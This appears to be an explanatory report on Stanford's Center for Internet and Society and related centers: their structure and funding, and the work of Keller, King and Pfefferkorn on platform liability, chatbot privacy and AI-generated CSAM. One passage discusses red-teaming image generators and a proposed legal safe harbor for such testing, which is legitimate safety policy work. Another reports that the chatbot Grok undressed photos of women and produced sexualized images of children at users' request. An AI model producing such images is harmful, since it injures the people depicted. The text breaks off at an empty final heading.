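# How Stanford's Center for Internet and Society relates to HAI, the Cyber Policy Center, the Internet Observatory and CodeX

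## The five bodies and where each sits in the university

The Center for Internet and Society (CIS) is a program at Stanford Law School that works on technology law and policy in the public interest. The law professor Lawrence Lessig founded it in 2000. Its researchers study how new technologies and the law affect each other, and what that means for public goods such as free speech, privacy and innovation. In 2019 Stanford opened two larger bodies with overlapping interests. One is the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The other was the Cyber Policy Center, whose programs included the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms. Several people who had run programs at CIS moved to these newer bodies. CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics, is also in the Law School, but it works on software that represents or applies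 law.

Stanford organizes most of its research through its schools, where a center may belong to a department or report to the school's dean. Stanford's policy *Establishing and Managing Independent Laboratories, Institutes and Centers* treats independent institutes as exceptions. Stanford counts 15 of them, all under the Vice Provost and Dean of Research, David Studdert. They include HAI and the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI), the parent of the Cyber Policy Center. Stanford says the dean of research appoints their directors and provides financial support. CIS and CodeX belong to the Law School. The Observatory was a program of the Cyber Policy Center, three levels below the dean of research.

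| Body | Parent | Leadership | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIS | Law School | Barbara van Schewick, faculty director | Public interest technology law and policy | Active |
| CodeX | Law School | Roland Vogl, executive director | Software that represents or applies law | Active |
| Cyber Policy Center | FSI, later FSI and the Law School | Nathaniel Persily, first with Dan Boneh, then with Jeff Hancock | Digital technology's effects on democracy, security and geopolitics | Replaced in September 2025 by the Tech Impact and Policy Center |
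| Internet Observatory | Cyber Policy Center | Alex Stamos, program director; Hancock, faculty director | Abuse of online platforms | Wound down in 2024 |
| HAI | Vice Provost and Dean of Research | James Landay, director | AI research, education and policy | Active; merged with Stanford Data Science in 2026 |

### CIS and CodeX in the Law School

CIS is part of a wider Law School program, the Stanford Program in Law, Science and Technology (LST), and its own staff is now very small. The center's *About Us* page lists two people under "Faculty & Staff": van Schewick, a law professor with a courtesy appointment in electrical engineering, and Elaine Adolfo, the associate director. The center also has affiliates, whose main post is usually elsewhere. *Stanford CIS*, a directory entry on the publishing platform Ghost, lists Ryan Calo and Bryant Walker Smith as affiliate scholars, and Jennifer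 Granick and Riana Pfefferkorn as non-residential fellows. Pfefferkorn is also a policy fellow at HAI. A name on the CIS website is therefore weak evidence that the person works there, and the center may not have funded an affiliate's article.

The center's money comes from the Law School's general budget, individual and organizational donors, foundation grants, court-awarded attorney's fees, and cy pres settlements. When class action money can't practically be distributed to the class, for example because a million people are each owed a few cents, a court may approve a cy pres payment to a nonprofit whose work serves their interests. CIS lists seven such awards between 2011 and 2018, most of them from privacy cases, including suits over Netflix's handling of customer data, the Google Buzz social network, and the data breach at the dating site Ashley Madison. Google and Facebook have given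 the center money both as donors and through settlements of suits against them.

CIS accepts donations only as unrestricted gifts, so a donor cannot tie money to a particular project. Foundation grants, however, are spent according to the budget in the center's application, and the center reports the results to the foundation. Van Schewick's salary and research support come entirely from the Law School, not from the CIS budget, and she has taken no corporate funding for her work.

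The donor list gives the year of each donor's latest gift. Facebook and the Knight Foundation last gave in 2019, and Google and Microsoft in 2018. The MacArthur Foundation and the National Science Foundation last gave in 2016. Seven carmakers, the parts supplier Bosch and the insurer State Farm last gave between 2013 and 2015. Nothing on the list is later than 2019, the year HAI and the Cyber Policy Center opened. These dates don't establish that the money followed the new institutions, because the list omits amounts and the Law School's own contribution, and CIS may have stopped updating it.

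CodeX is closer to CIS on the organization chart than the other bodies are. CIS belongs to LST. Vogl is executive director of both LST and CodeX, according to Stanford Law School's *Tech Law and Policy* page. The connection is mostly administrative, because CIS works on what the law about technology should be, while CodeX works on computational law, the representation of legal rules in a form that a computer can apply to facts.

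### From the Cyber Initiative to the Cyber Policy Center

The CIS donor list includes another part of Stanford, the Stanford Cyber Initiative, which last supported CIS in 2016. The Initiative was an earlier attempt to connect the university's scattered work on networks and security. Campus Technology's *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy* (2014) dates its launch to November 2014. The money came from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, whose president at the time, Larry Kramer, was a former dean of Stanford Law School. The foundation gave $15 million each to Stanford, Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its grant record, *Stanford University* (2014), lists a 36-month term and two themes, one covering trustworthiness and security and the other covering governance, values and the public interest.

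CIS was involved in the initiative from its launch. The Freeman Spogli Institute's announcement, *Cyber Initiative tackles Internet technology concerns*, lists CIS among the existing research hubs the initiative would work with, alongside the Computer Security Lab and the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford. Van Schewick and Dan Boneh, a computer scientist who specializes in cryptography, sat on the steering committee. The initiative was to organize seminars and working groups and support research awards within the university, which may explain how it became a CIS donor.

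The Cyber Policy Center probably grew out of this initiative. The center kept a web page titled "Stanford Cyber Initiative Homepage", but the text was about the center and listed Boneh as one of two co-directors. The page also listed $4,654,800 in research funding distributed and 32 research projects, which would suit the initiative, since giving out research money was one of its jobs. But this evidence does not establish a formal succession. The Freeman Spogli Institute's own history of the center, *The Cyber Policy Center Turns Two* (2021), starts in June 2019 and does not mention the initiative.

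By that account, FSI opened the center with Boneh and Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, as founding co-directors. Elections were the immediate concern. The 2016 presidential race had shown how disinformation could spread online, and the center marked its launch with a report containing 45 recommendations for protecting the 2020 vote. It began with four programs:

- the Internet Observatory;
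- the Program on Democracy and the Internet;
- the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, which included a project on China's digital policy;
- the Global Digital Policy Incubator, which worked on human rights and democratic norms online.

By 2021 the Cyber Policy Center had added the Social Media Lab, under the psychologist Jeff Hancock, and the Program on Platform Regulation, under Daphne Keller, who had come from CIS. That year the center thanked 14 funders, again without giving amounts. They included HAI, foundations such as Ford, Hewlett and Charles Koch, and federal agencies: the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

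The Observatory's purpose was to study abuse of the internet in real time, with a focus on social media, and to turn the findings into training and policy. Its first program director was Alex Stamos, who also taught on the subject. Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Craigslist founder's charity, gave $5 million toward hiring a team of nearly a dozen people, according to an announcement preserved in a public wiki entry, LittleSis' *Stanford Internet Observatory and Stanford Cyber Policy Center have/had a hierarchical relationship*. The Hewlett Foundation also made a grant for the Observatory's teaching, research and publishing on trust and safety, the industry's name for work against abuse on platforms. The Observatory wound down in 2024, in June according to LittleSis.

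### The Law School's partnership with the center

When the Cyber Policy Center opened, the Law School had no formal share in it, although Persily was on the law faculty. The center later became a joint initiative of FSI and the Law School, most likely between the middle of 2021 and the beginning of 2023. Stanford Law School's announcement of the change is undated, but FSI's 2021 anniversary article describes the center as an FSI body only. By February 6, 2023, when Hancock replaced Boneh as co-director, the center was calling itself a joint initiative, as Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Jeff Hancock Named Co-Director of the Cyber Policy Center* (2023) shows.

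The change brought the center more support from the Law School. Jenny Martinez, then the school's dean, said the partnership would strengthen faculty research, and Persily expected it to "fully integrate" the law professors who worked on technology with the center's team. The announcement does not mention CIS. For a few years, the Law School had CIS as its own internet policy center and shared a much larger one with an institution outside the school.

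The arrangement lasted until September 2025. According to an archive notice on its *About* page, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center ended that month, and its work continues, with a broader scope, as the Tech Impact and Policy Center. Hancock is the new center's founding director. *The Tech Impact & Policy Center*, published by the new center, lists four programs: AI and digital literacy, young people and phones, AI and the future of social science, and the redesign of social media. These are closer to Hancock's field, the psychology of technology, than to law. Some of the older trust and safety work continues, including an annual conference and a journal.

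It is unclear whether the Law School is still a formal partner. The evidence suggests it is not, though none of it is an announcement that the partnership has ended. The new center describes itself as part of FSI and does not name the Law School. Persily, who co-directed the old center from the Law School's side, is listed on the school's technology page as a senior fellow at FSI and co-director of the Law School AI Initiative, with no post at the new center. The only evidence that the partnership continues is Stanford Law School's *Cyber Policy Center* page, which still describes a joint initiative. That page also still lists Boneh as co-director, nearly four years after he stepped down, so it is poor evidence of the current arrangement.

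### HAI, outside any one school

The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Chris Manning and James Landay founded HAI in 2019 with John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former Stanford provost. They drew on faculty from all seven of the university's schools. In Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI’s next era* (2026), Landay explains that the founders wanted viewpoints from across society to shape AI. Law is one of many disciplines at the institute. Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* page lists Daniel Ho, a law professor, as an associate director, along with a physicist, a statistician and a professor of music.

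In May 2026, HAI merged with Stanford Data Science, the university's program for research with large datasets, and kept the HAI name. The merger combined HAI's network of more than 400 scholars with Stanford Data Science's computing cluster. In Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026), President Jonathan Levin calls the merged institute "the front door for AI at Stanford." Landay, who had shared the director's post with Li and Etchemendy, became sole director, and Russell Wald is executive director. Li now advises Stanford's president on AI and co-chairs HAI's advisory council with John Hennessy, a former president of the university.

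HAI is large by the standards of a policy center. Its income in the 2025 fiscal year was $36.2 million, according to its annual report (Stanford HAI, 2025). Gifts and other income supplied $30.3 million of that, endowment payouts $4.6 million and sponsored research $1.4 million. Most of the spending went to research, operations and programs for the whole university, so the total is a poor guide to the size of the policy budget.

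In their policy work, HAI's staff and scholars mainly write for governments and teach the people who work in them. In the 2024–25 academic year HAI published nine policy briefs, two issue briefs and two white papers, and answered four federal requests for comment. Every August it brings senior congressional staff to campus for a three-day course on AI, which 25 people attended in 2025. It also ran a shorter course that year for 44 California state government staff. Stanford HAI's *Policy* page lists summer fellowships that place graduate students in Washington and seed grants for policy research. As an example of its influence, HAI cites the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, to which its researchers contributed at the governor's request. HAI describes the report as a reference point in the debates that led to the state's first significant law on the most advanced AI models.

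HAI also had five policy fellows in 2025. Jason Elliott covered California, Jennifer King covered privacy and data, and Marietje Schaake covered international policy. Rohini Kosoglu and Riana Pfefferkorn had the general title of policy fellow. King and Pfefferkorn had worked at CIS.

Schaake is the clearest example of someone HAI and the Cyber Policy Center shared almost from the day they opened. A Dutch politician, she sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 and initiated its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favoring some traffic over other traffic. As she left, FSI and HAI jointly announced her appointment. She became the Cyber Policy Center's first international policy director, hired to research cyber policy, teach, and represent the center to governments and companies. She also became HAI's first international policy fellow, a role meant to help faculty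 turn research into practical recommendations. Gunda Werner Institute's *Marietje Schaake* profile lists her starting date as November 1, less than five months after the Cyber Policy Center's launch event. She kept both connections for years, and a later biography, Stanford HAI's *Marietje Schaake*, describes her as a fellow of each.

Rob Reich, a political scientist, also held positions at both HAI and the Cyber Policy Center. He was an associate director of HAI when he welcomed Schaake, and one of three leaders of the center's Program on Democracy and the Internet. HAI helped fund the center and listed it under *Research Centers & Partners*. CIS's donor list includes neither HAI nor the Cyber Policy Center.

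## Two CIS directors who left in 2020: platform regulation and consumer privacy

Two program directors left CIS in 2020. Daphne Keller, its director of intermediary liability, moved to the Cyber Policy Center and started a program there. Jennifer King, its director of consumer privacy, later became the Privacy and Data Policy Fellow at HAI. The CIS staff page now lists nobody in either role.

### What intermediary liability means

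Intermediary liability is the law on when an online service is responsible for what its users post. Suppose a woman writes on a social network that her former boss harassed her. The boss tells the network the post is false and defamatory and demands its removal. The network has no good way to find out who is right, so its decision will depend mostly on how much a mistake could cost it.

In the United States, the network could leave the post up with little legal risk. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, as the Knight Foundation (2019) summarizes it, shields technology companies from liability for what their users post, though the boss can still sue the woman. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, however, a copyright owner can send a service a notice, and a service that ignores it may lose its protection from liability. If the same procedure covered defamation, the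 network would have good reason to delete the post even if it were true, because one post is worth almost nothing to the network and a lawsuit is expensive. Lawmakers could instead require removal only after a court has found the post illegal.

Keller compared these rules in a blog post on the PACT Act, a 2020 Senate bill that would have narrowed Section 230. She thought the court order rule was the easiest change to defend, though some claimants win by default or forge an order, and a harmful post can stay up until a judge rules. Private notices worried her more because, she warned, anyone alleging defamation could use them to remove a #MeToo post or a link to news coverage critical of a politician.

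### Keller at CIS and the Cyber Policy Center

Until 2015, Keller was an associate general counsel at Google, where she had primary responsibility for the search products and advised on individual takedown decisions. Stanford Law School's *Daphne Keller* profile lists her publications from the CIS years, including a 2018 article on how Europe's liability laws fit with its data protection regulation (the GDPR) and a 2019 Hoover Institution essay, *Who Do You Sue?*, on removals that mix government pressure with company policy. A state that is not allowed to censor a post itself can pressure a platform to delete it under the platform's own terms of service, and the user then has trouble challenging the state's part in the decision.

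In 2014 CIS also launched the World Intermediary Liability Map, a free database of statutes, court rulings and proposed laws on the subject, arranged by country. Giancarlo Frosio developed it, and Jennifer Granick, then the center's director of civil liberties, oversaw it. It covered almost 50 jurisdictions in its first year, according to Stanford Law School's *CIS Maps Intermediary Liability*. In 2018, when Keller was director of intermediary liability, the CIS fellow Luiz Fernando Marrey Moncau led a rebuild. It added pages on topics such as copyright, a better search tool, and map layers that showed, for example, how the "right to be forgotten" was spreading, according to Stanford CIS's *Updated version of online WILMap provides improved functionality* (2018). Volunteers around the world supplied the map's entries.

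Daphne Keller's CIS post ended in 2020, according to her profile at the Knight First Amendment Institute, and by September of that year she was running the new Program on Platform Regulation at the Cyber Policy Center. In an interview about the launch, Keller said that colleagues there, including Marietje Schaake, Alex Stamos and Nathaniel Persily, were working on overlapping issues, and that they could do much more together than individually. She gave no reason for leaving CIS.

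The program mainly analyzed how proposed laws would affect users' rights, companies and competition. In her PACT Act post, for example, she praised the senators for thinking about how moderation works in practice, but objected to requiring platforms to take content down within 24 hours of a notice, arguing that they would delete important speech whenever they were unsure. She also argued that vague standards, such as liability for "recklessness," favor the biggest companies, which can afford to litigate until a court defines the word.

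Later she raised the same concerns with legislatures and courts. In 2021 she testified to a European Parliament committee about the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, and in 2022 she testified to a US Senate subcommittee about platform transparency. She also filed Supreme Court briefs in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), with the American Civil Liberties Union, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on behalf of the political scientist Francis Fukuyama.

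### Who paid for the work

The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Announcing the New Program on Platform Regulation* lists the Knight Foundation, the Charles Koch Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and Microsoft as the program's funders. Of these, only Knight and Microsoft are also on the CIS donor list, although Hewlett money may have reached CIS through the Stanford Cyber Initiative.

Two funders paid for both CIS and the new program, but that doesn't mean their money moved with Keller. Their gifts to CIS were unrestricted, and the announcement of the new program gives no amounts or dates.

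The Knight Foundation comes closest to a link. In November 2019 it announced $150,000 for research and teaching at Stanford on content moderation, antitrust and competition policy, under Keller, Fukuyama and David Freeman Engstrom. It named the university as the recipient but no center within it. The grant could be the 2019 gift on the CIS list, the beginning of Knight's support for the Cyber Policy Center program, or separate from both. Knight was also funding this kind of research across the country, and Stanford was one of 22 recipients in that round.

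The Charles Koch Foundation announced its grant in September 2020 for Keller's study of intermediary liability and civil liberties. According to the foundation's *New Stanford program will explore implications of making companies responsible* (2020), the money would let her hire a research fellow and graduate students, conduct research, educate the public about content moderation, and bring experts together. For Keller's field, at least, the move coincided with support from a foundation that CIS does not list as a funder.

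### Back to the Law School, but not to CIS

Keller is now Director of Platform Regulation at LST, the Law School program that also contains CIS. The change probably came in the second half of 2025. Lawfare's podcast episode *Censorship, Civilizational Allies, and Codes of Practice* (2025) still introduced her on June 10 as director of the program at the Cyber Policy Center. Stanford University's *Daphne Keller* profile, which lists her 2025–26 courses, gives the LST title. Neither source gives a starting date.

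Her Stanford profiles don't give a reason for the move either. The most likely reason is the Cyber Policy Center's closure that September, since its successor does not list a program on platform regulation. She may still have some connection there, because the successor's website has a profile of her, Freeman Spogli Institute's *Daphne Keller*, with the new LST title.

It is less clear what happened to the rest of Keller's program. At least one other person from the CIS work joined her at the Cyber Policy Center. Joan Barata, a specialist in freedom of expression, was the CIS intermediary liability fellow in 2019, according to RightsCon's *Joan Barata* (2019), and by 2025 he was a fellow in her program at the Center. Tech Policy Press' *Joan Barata* profile now describes that fellowship in the past tense, which suggests that not all of the team returned to the Law School with Keller.

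The change was smaller for Keller than the titles suggest. She had been teaching internet speech law at the Law School while she worked at the Cyber Policy Center. She also writes for the CIS blog, where she published a primer on cross-border speech regulation in 2025. CIS lists her as a non-residential fellow, still with her old Cyber Policy Center title.

CIS no longer appears to have a staffed program on intermediary liability, but Stanford CIS's *Welcome to the Stanford World Intermediary Liability Map* is still online and invites readers to search the database. The page shows no date for the latest update, which is a real problem for a legal reference. The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act four years after the map's 2018 rebuild, and a reader can't tell from the front page whether the volunteers have kept up with changes in the law.

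### King at CIS

King joined CIS in May 2018, soon after finishing a doctorate in information science at Berkeley. Before her academic career, she worked on security and products at internet companies, including Yahoo. Stanford Law School (2018) announced that she would lead the center's research on consumer privacy, while Albert Gidari, its consulting director of privacy, focused on government surveillance.

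She studied what people expect to happen to their information when they use social networks, smartphones and connected devices, and how far the technology departs from those expectations. She has also worked on genetic privacy and on "dark patterns," designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a consent screen with a large "accept" button and a hidden "decline" link. AI was one of many subjects she worked on. Her profiles list the CIS post as 2018–2020 and include no reason for her departure.

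### From consumer privacy to AI training data

At HAI, King's main question became what AI developers may do with personal data. In their HAI white paper *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, King and Meinhardt (2024) argue that existing privacy law can't answer it well. Most of that law is based on the Fair Information Practices, principles from the United States in the early 1970s, when the main concern was government record-keeping. The principles let people find out what data an organization has about them, correct mistakes and prevent new uses, but they assume that the organization has a legitimate need to collect the data.

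Some of the principles do restrict AI developers. One requires organizations to collect only the data they need, and another requires them to use it only for the purpose they stated. King and Meinhardt expect these limits to be too weak, because AI gives companies a strong incentive to gather as much data as they can. They also argue that individual rights can't address harms to society as a whole. Genetic data shows part of the difficulty, because a person who hands over their DNA also reveals something about relatives, who had no say in it.

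The white paper makes three proposals. Companies should ask people to opt in to data collection instead of leaving them to opt out. Regulators should follow data through the whole process of building an AI system, starting with where the developer got it. And governments should support intermediaries and software that exercise people's data rights for them, since few people have time to negotiate with every company they deal with.

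King then looked at what developers tell their customers. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the chatbot privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates these companies had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find policies that appeared only at sign-up or in the settings. This gave them 28 documents. They coded the documents by hand, mostly against the principles of California's consumer privacy law, and a second member of the team reviewed each person's coding. The main findings were:

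- All six companies appeared to train their models on customers' chats by default. Anthropic had asked users to opt in until it announced a change in August 2025.
- Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept chats indefinitely. The other three set time limits but appeared to keep some chats indefinitely too, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.
- Four companies appeared to train on teenagers' chats, although Google did so only if the teenager opted in.
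- Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training.
- Business customers generally had their chats excluded from training without having to ask.

The study measures what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A developer that removed personal details without saying so would look worse than it should. Some of the results also have little evidence behind them. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot, but their table marks the company "Not Specified." The findings on Google are inconsistent. The researchers write that they found no clear way to opt out of training, but their table lists one. These problems don't undermine the broader finding that the policies are hard to use, since the researchers had to read six documents to learn how OpenAI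 handled chats.

On November 18, 2025, King presented the results to a House subcommittee in testimony about the risks of chatbots. *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (King, 2025) concentrated on health. The federal medical privacy law covers what patients tell a doctor, but not what they tell a general-purpose chatbot. Chatbots also encourage people to keep talking, so users may reveal far more than they would in a search query. Researchers had shown that language models can memorize text from the web in their training data and repeat it word for word, and King warned that this would be more serious with private conversations.

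King specifically asked Congress to stop developers from training on chats by default, building on the white paper's general case for opt-in. She said developers that do train on chats should have to remove personal information and leave out entire conversations about sensitive subjects such as health. She also recommended possible limits on chat session length, public reporting of harms to users, and access to chatbot training data for vetted researchers. She was speaking in a personal capacity, so these recommendations are not HAI's official position.

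King has since become more critical of existing law. The 2024 white paper expected current privacy frameworks, including the GDPR, to have some limited effect. In *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, King and Saade (2026) call those frameworks "fundamentally incompatible" with the way developers build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

Stanford CIS lists King as a non-residential fellow, and its website has summaries of both the 2026 brief and her testimony. HAI published the brief, and King gave the testimony five years after her CIS post ended.

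### Why only one subject became AI policy

In all three positions, Keller has mainly studied what happens to lawful speech when the law holds platforms responsible for what their users do. Some of her recent work involves AI. She has written about data collection for AI, and in August 2025 she published a paper against the NO FAKES bill, which would regulate digital imitations of people's voices and likenesses. But she treats the bill as a speech law, much as she treated the PACT Act.

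King still studies consent and the use of personal data, but the companies she studies now include AI developers, which want the data for a new purpose. HAI probably encouraged the change, since AI is the institute's focus. It may well have happened anyway, because hundreds of millions of people began confiding in chatbots after she left CIS, which gave consumer privacy researchers at any center reason to study the practice. She also still works on older privacy questions. In August 2026 she and three coauthors published a brief on whether data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, comply with California's privacy laws. The subject would have fitted her job at CIS, but the title listed on Stanford HAI's *Jennifer King* page is *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI*.

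## The Internet Observatory, and encryption and AI abuse research after CIS

Riana Pfefferkorn also went from CIS to HAI, but she spent about three years at the Internet Observatory in between. She came to Stanford from a law firm in 2015 and became associate director of surveillance and cybersecurity at CIS, according to her Stanford HAI profile. She joined the Observatory by mid-2021 and HAI in July 2024. She has written for the CIS blog throughout.

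### Encryption and deepfakes

At CIS, Pfefferkorn worked mainly on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the participants can read them. Police have long asked technology companies for a way around it. Fighting child abuse is one of their strongest arguments, because a company that can't read its users' messages can't scan them for illegal images. Pfefferkorn defends encryption and also studies child safety. In one project, she surveyed how platforms use safety methods that don't require reading users' messages, such as acting on a recipient's complaint.

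She also wrote early about the use of deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio made with AI) as evidence in court. In a 2020 law journal article, which she summarized in the interview *Riana Pfefferkorn* (Stanford HAI, 2024), she argued that judges could handle deepfakes without new authentication rules. Courts have dealt with forgeries for hundreds of years and already have rules for deciding whether evidence is authentic. Photoshop raised the same worry in the 1990s.

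The article also predicted the opposite problem, known as the "liar's dividend." Once people know how easy it is to fake a video, a defendant can claim that a genuine, damaging one is fake. By 2024 Pfefferkorn could point to two examples, in a wrongful-death suit against Tesla and in a case over the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

### AI-generated abuse images and the First Amendment

Much of her later work is about AI CSAM, child sexual abuse material made or altered with generative AI. Her colleagues at the Observatory worked on the subject before she did. In June 2023, they and Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology to protect children from sexual abuse, warned that AI models could now produce realistic CSAM, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation*.

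That December the Observatory found hundreds of known abuse images in LAION, an open dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators, according to its *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. PBS's figure of more than 3,200 counts suspected images. The dataset is an index of links to images elsewhere on the web. In August 2024 its maintainers deleted more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

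A 2023 paper by Observatory researcher David Thiel inspired Pfefferkorn to write about the law on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Her paper, which Lawfare published in February 2024, argued that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not all of it. She summarized the paper for CIS readers in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*.

The difference depends largely on whether the image shows a real child. The government can ban ordinary abuse images because making them harms a child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to extend that reasoning to images made without a real child. A picture of a child who doesn't exist may therefore be lawful unless it meets the separate, stricter legal test for obscenity. A fake nude of a real classmate has no such protection, because it harms her. Pfefferkorn predicted that prosecutors would turn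 to obscenity law, and in May 2024 they did so when they indicted a Wisconsin man.

The LAION finding makes this line harder to draw. If a developer trained a generator on photographs of real child abuse, those photographs contributed even to its pictures of imaginary children. The court did not decide in 2002 whether that is enough to remove constitutional protection.

Platforms have little reason to sort images this way. Federal law requires them to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs a national tip line. Pfefferkorn expected them to report all of it, legal or not, and overload the tip line, which already received more than 30 million reports a year.

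### What schools and platforms were doing

Pfefferkorn and her coauthors returned to that prediction in a larger study, which the Cyber Policy Center published in May 2025. She was at HAI by then. They interviewed 52 people, including educators, platform staff, police, legislative staff and victims. They also coded state laws and analyzed documents from four public school districts.

According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, platforms were reporting the CSAM they found, as she had expected, but did not systematically check whether it was AI-generated. That left the national center and the police to work it out, because they need to know whether there is a real child to rescue. Frontline platform staff thought that AI CSAM was still rare on their services, but their impression is weak evidence, since their companies weren't consistently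 identifying it.

The study also covered "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. From mid-2023, boys at several American schools reportedly used AI to make such pictures of their female classmates. The researchers could not tell how common this was. In *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief based on the study, Pfefferkorn notes that the reported incidents were spread across the country but were very few among more than 54 million schoolchildren. Most schools were not warning students about the apps or training staff to respond, and some that had an incident handled it badly.

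Many states had made AI CSAM a crime without deciding what to do when the offender is a child. A 14-year-old who makes a fake nude of a classmate could be charged under a law written for adult offenders, and his school may not know whether it has to report him. Pfefferkorn recommends that states decide whether schools must report these cases and consider defining the behavior as cyberbullying. For minors, she prefers behavior-change programs over punishment.

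### The case for a legal safe harbor

The researchers also found that legal risk discouraged AI companies from red teaming their own models. Red teaming means attacking a system as a malicious user would, to find its weaknesses. Companies can freely test for most kinds of harm this way, but a tester who gets an image generator to produce CSAM may have committed a serious federal crime, even if the purpose was to fix the model.

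Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor, a law protecting companies that do this testing from prosecution. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, compared it with the alternatives:

- The Justice Department could promise publicly not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research. A later administration could withdraw the promise.
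- The president could issue an executive order, with the same weakness.
- Individual companies could make private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for a whole industry.
- States could exempt testers, as Arkansas has done, but a state exemption gives no protection from federal law.

The main worry about a safe harbor is that offenders would pose as safety testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors. She has also met the political objection in Congress that the law would help big technology companies when they deserve punishment.

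Some change does seem needed. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that his organization would do more testing if it knew which parts were legal. But a safe harbor only permits testing, so it would help a company that wants a safer model but do little about one that doesn't care.

The issue became more urgent in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, edited photos to undress women at users' request and produced sexualized images of children. Stanford HAI lists a *New York Times* article from that month in which Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbor.

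The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 outlaws nonconsensual deepfake pornography of adults or minors. The act was already law when Mithani reported in September 2025 that testers still had no federal protection.

Pfefferkorn discussed the act in a December 2025 CIS blog post, *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, about President Trump's executive order against state regulation of AI. The order directed officials to propose a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. Pfefferkorn pointed out that this exemption formally covers only the proposed law, not other parts of the order, such as a new task force to sue states. She still expected the administration to leave state AI CSAM laws alone, because most of them punish the person who makes or shares the image and place little burden on AI companies, and because suing a state over child protection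 would look terrible.

### The Election Integrity Partnership

The Observatory's critics focused mostly on its election work. Its first director, Alex Stamos, came to Stanford in 2018. He had been chief security officer at Facebook, where his teams investigated terrorism, child abuse and government manipulation of the platform. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Interview of Alexander Stamos* (2023), he listed the Observatory's subjects as child safety, the promotion of self-harm, generative AI, and influence campaigns by countries such as China, Iran and Russia.

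In the summer of 2020 the Observatory organized the Election Integrity Partnership with three other institutions. They tracked rumors about how the election worked, such as false voting dates or stories of discarded ballots. About 100 people took part, including 50 from Stanford, of whom 42 were student research assistants.

In one example Stamos gave, a member of Kentucky's election board complained in October 2020 about a fake Facebook page in the board's name. The complaint reached the Partnership through a nonprofit clearinghouse for election officials. A student opened the case, found a related website and Twitter account, and traced the site to a marketing firm whose owner had supported a Democratic candidate. The Partnership reported the accounts, and the platforms removed them for impersonation.

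After the election the Observatory and its partners started the Virality Project, which published weekly reports on popular claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Neither project received public money, according to Stamos.

### The charge of censorship

Critics saw the Observatory's projects as a way for the government to suppress speech it could not legally ban. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, was investigating whether federal officials had "coerced or colluded with" companies to censor lawful speech. The committee subpoenaed the Observatory on April 12, 2023. By June it was threatening enforcement because Stanford had not handed over the projects' case files, known as tickets. In the committee's *Chairman Jordan Presses Stanford on Subpoena Compliance for Censorship Investigation* (2023), Jordan wrote that there was evidence the Observatory was "involved in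 the censorship of disfavored speech."

The committee's staff later published a 103-page report. According to Fox News, the report described emails in which Department of Homeland Security officials helped create the Partnership and worked with it to suppress posts.

America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Stephen Miller, made the same charge in court. On May 2, 2023, it sued Stamos, the Observatory's research manager Renée DiResta, and several institutions. It filed the suit for Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against COVID-19 restrictions, and Jim Hoft, founder of the website The Gateway Pundit. America First Legal said in *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory* that the defendants had "conspired with the federal government to target and censor conservative political speech."

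The charge is partly true, because the Partnership did send posts to platforms and sometimes recommended removing them. Jordan quoted the Partnership's claim that four large platforms responded to at least 75% of the tickets that tagged them. But a response could be a message saying that the post broke no rule. DiResta says the platforms took no action about two-thirds of the time and mostly added labels when they did act.

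Stamos told the committee that the Partnership had no power to remove or label anything. He also corrected a popular claim that it had censored 22 million tweets. That number was the Partnership's estimate, made after the election, of how many tweets had mentioned the rumors it studied. He said the Partnership had invited the Republican National Committee to send in reports but got no reply.

### The Observatory winds down

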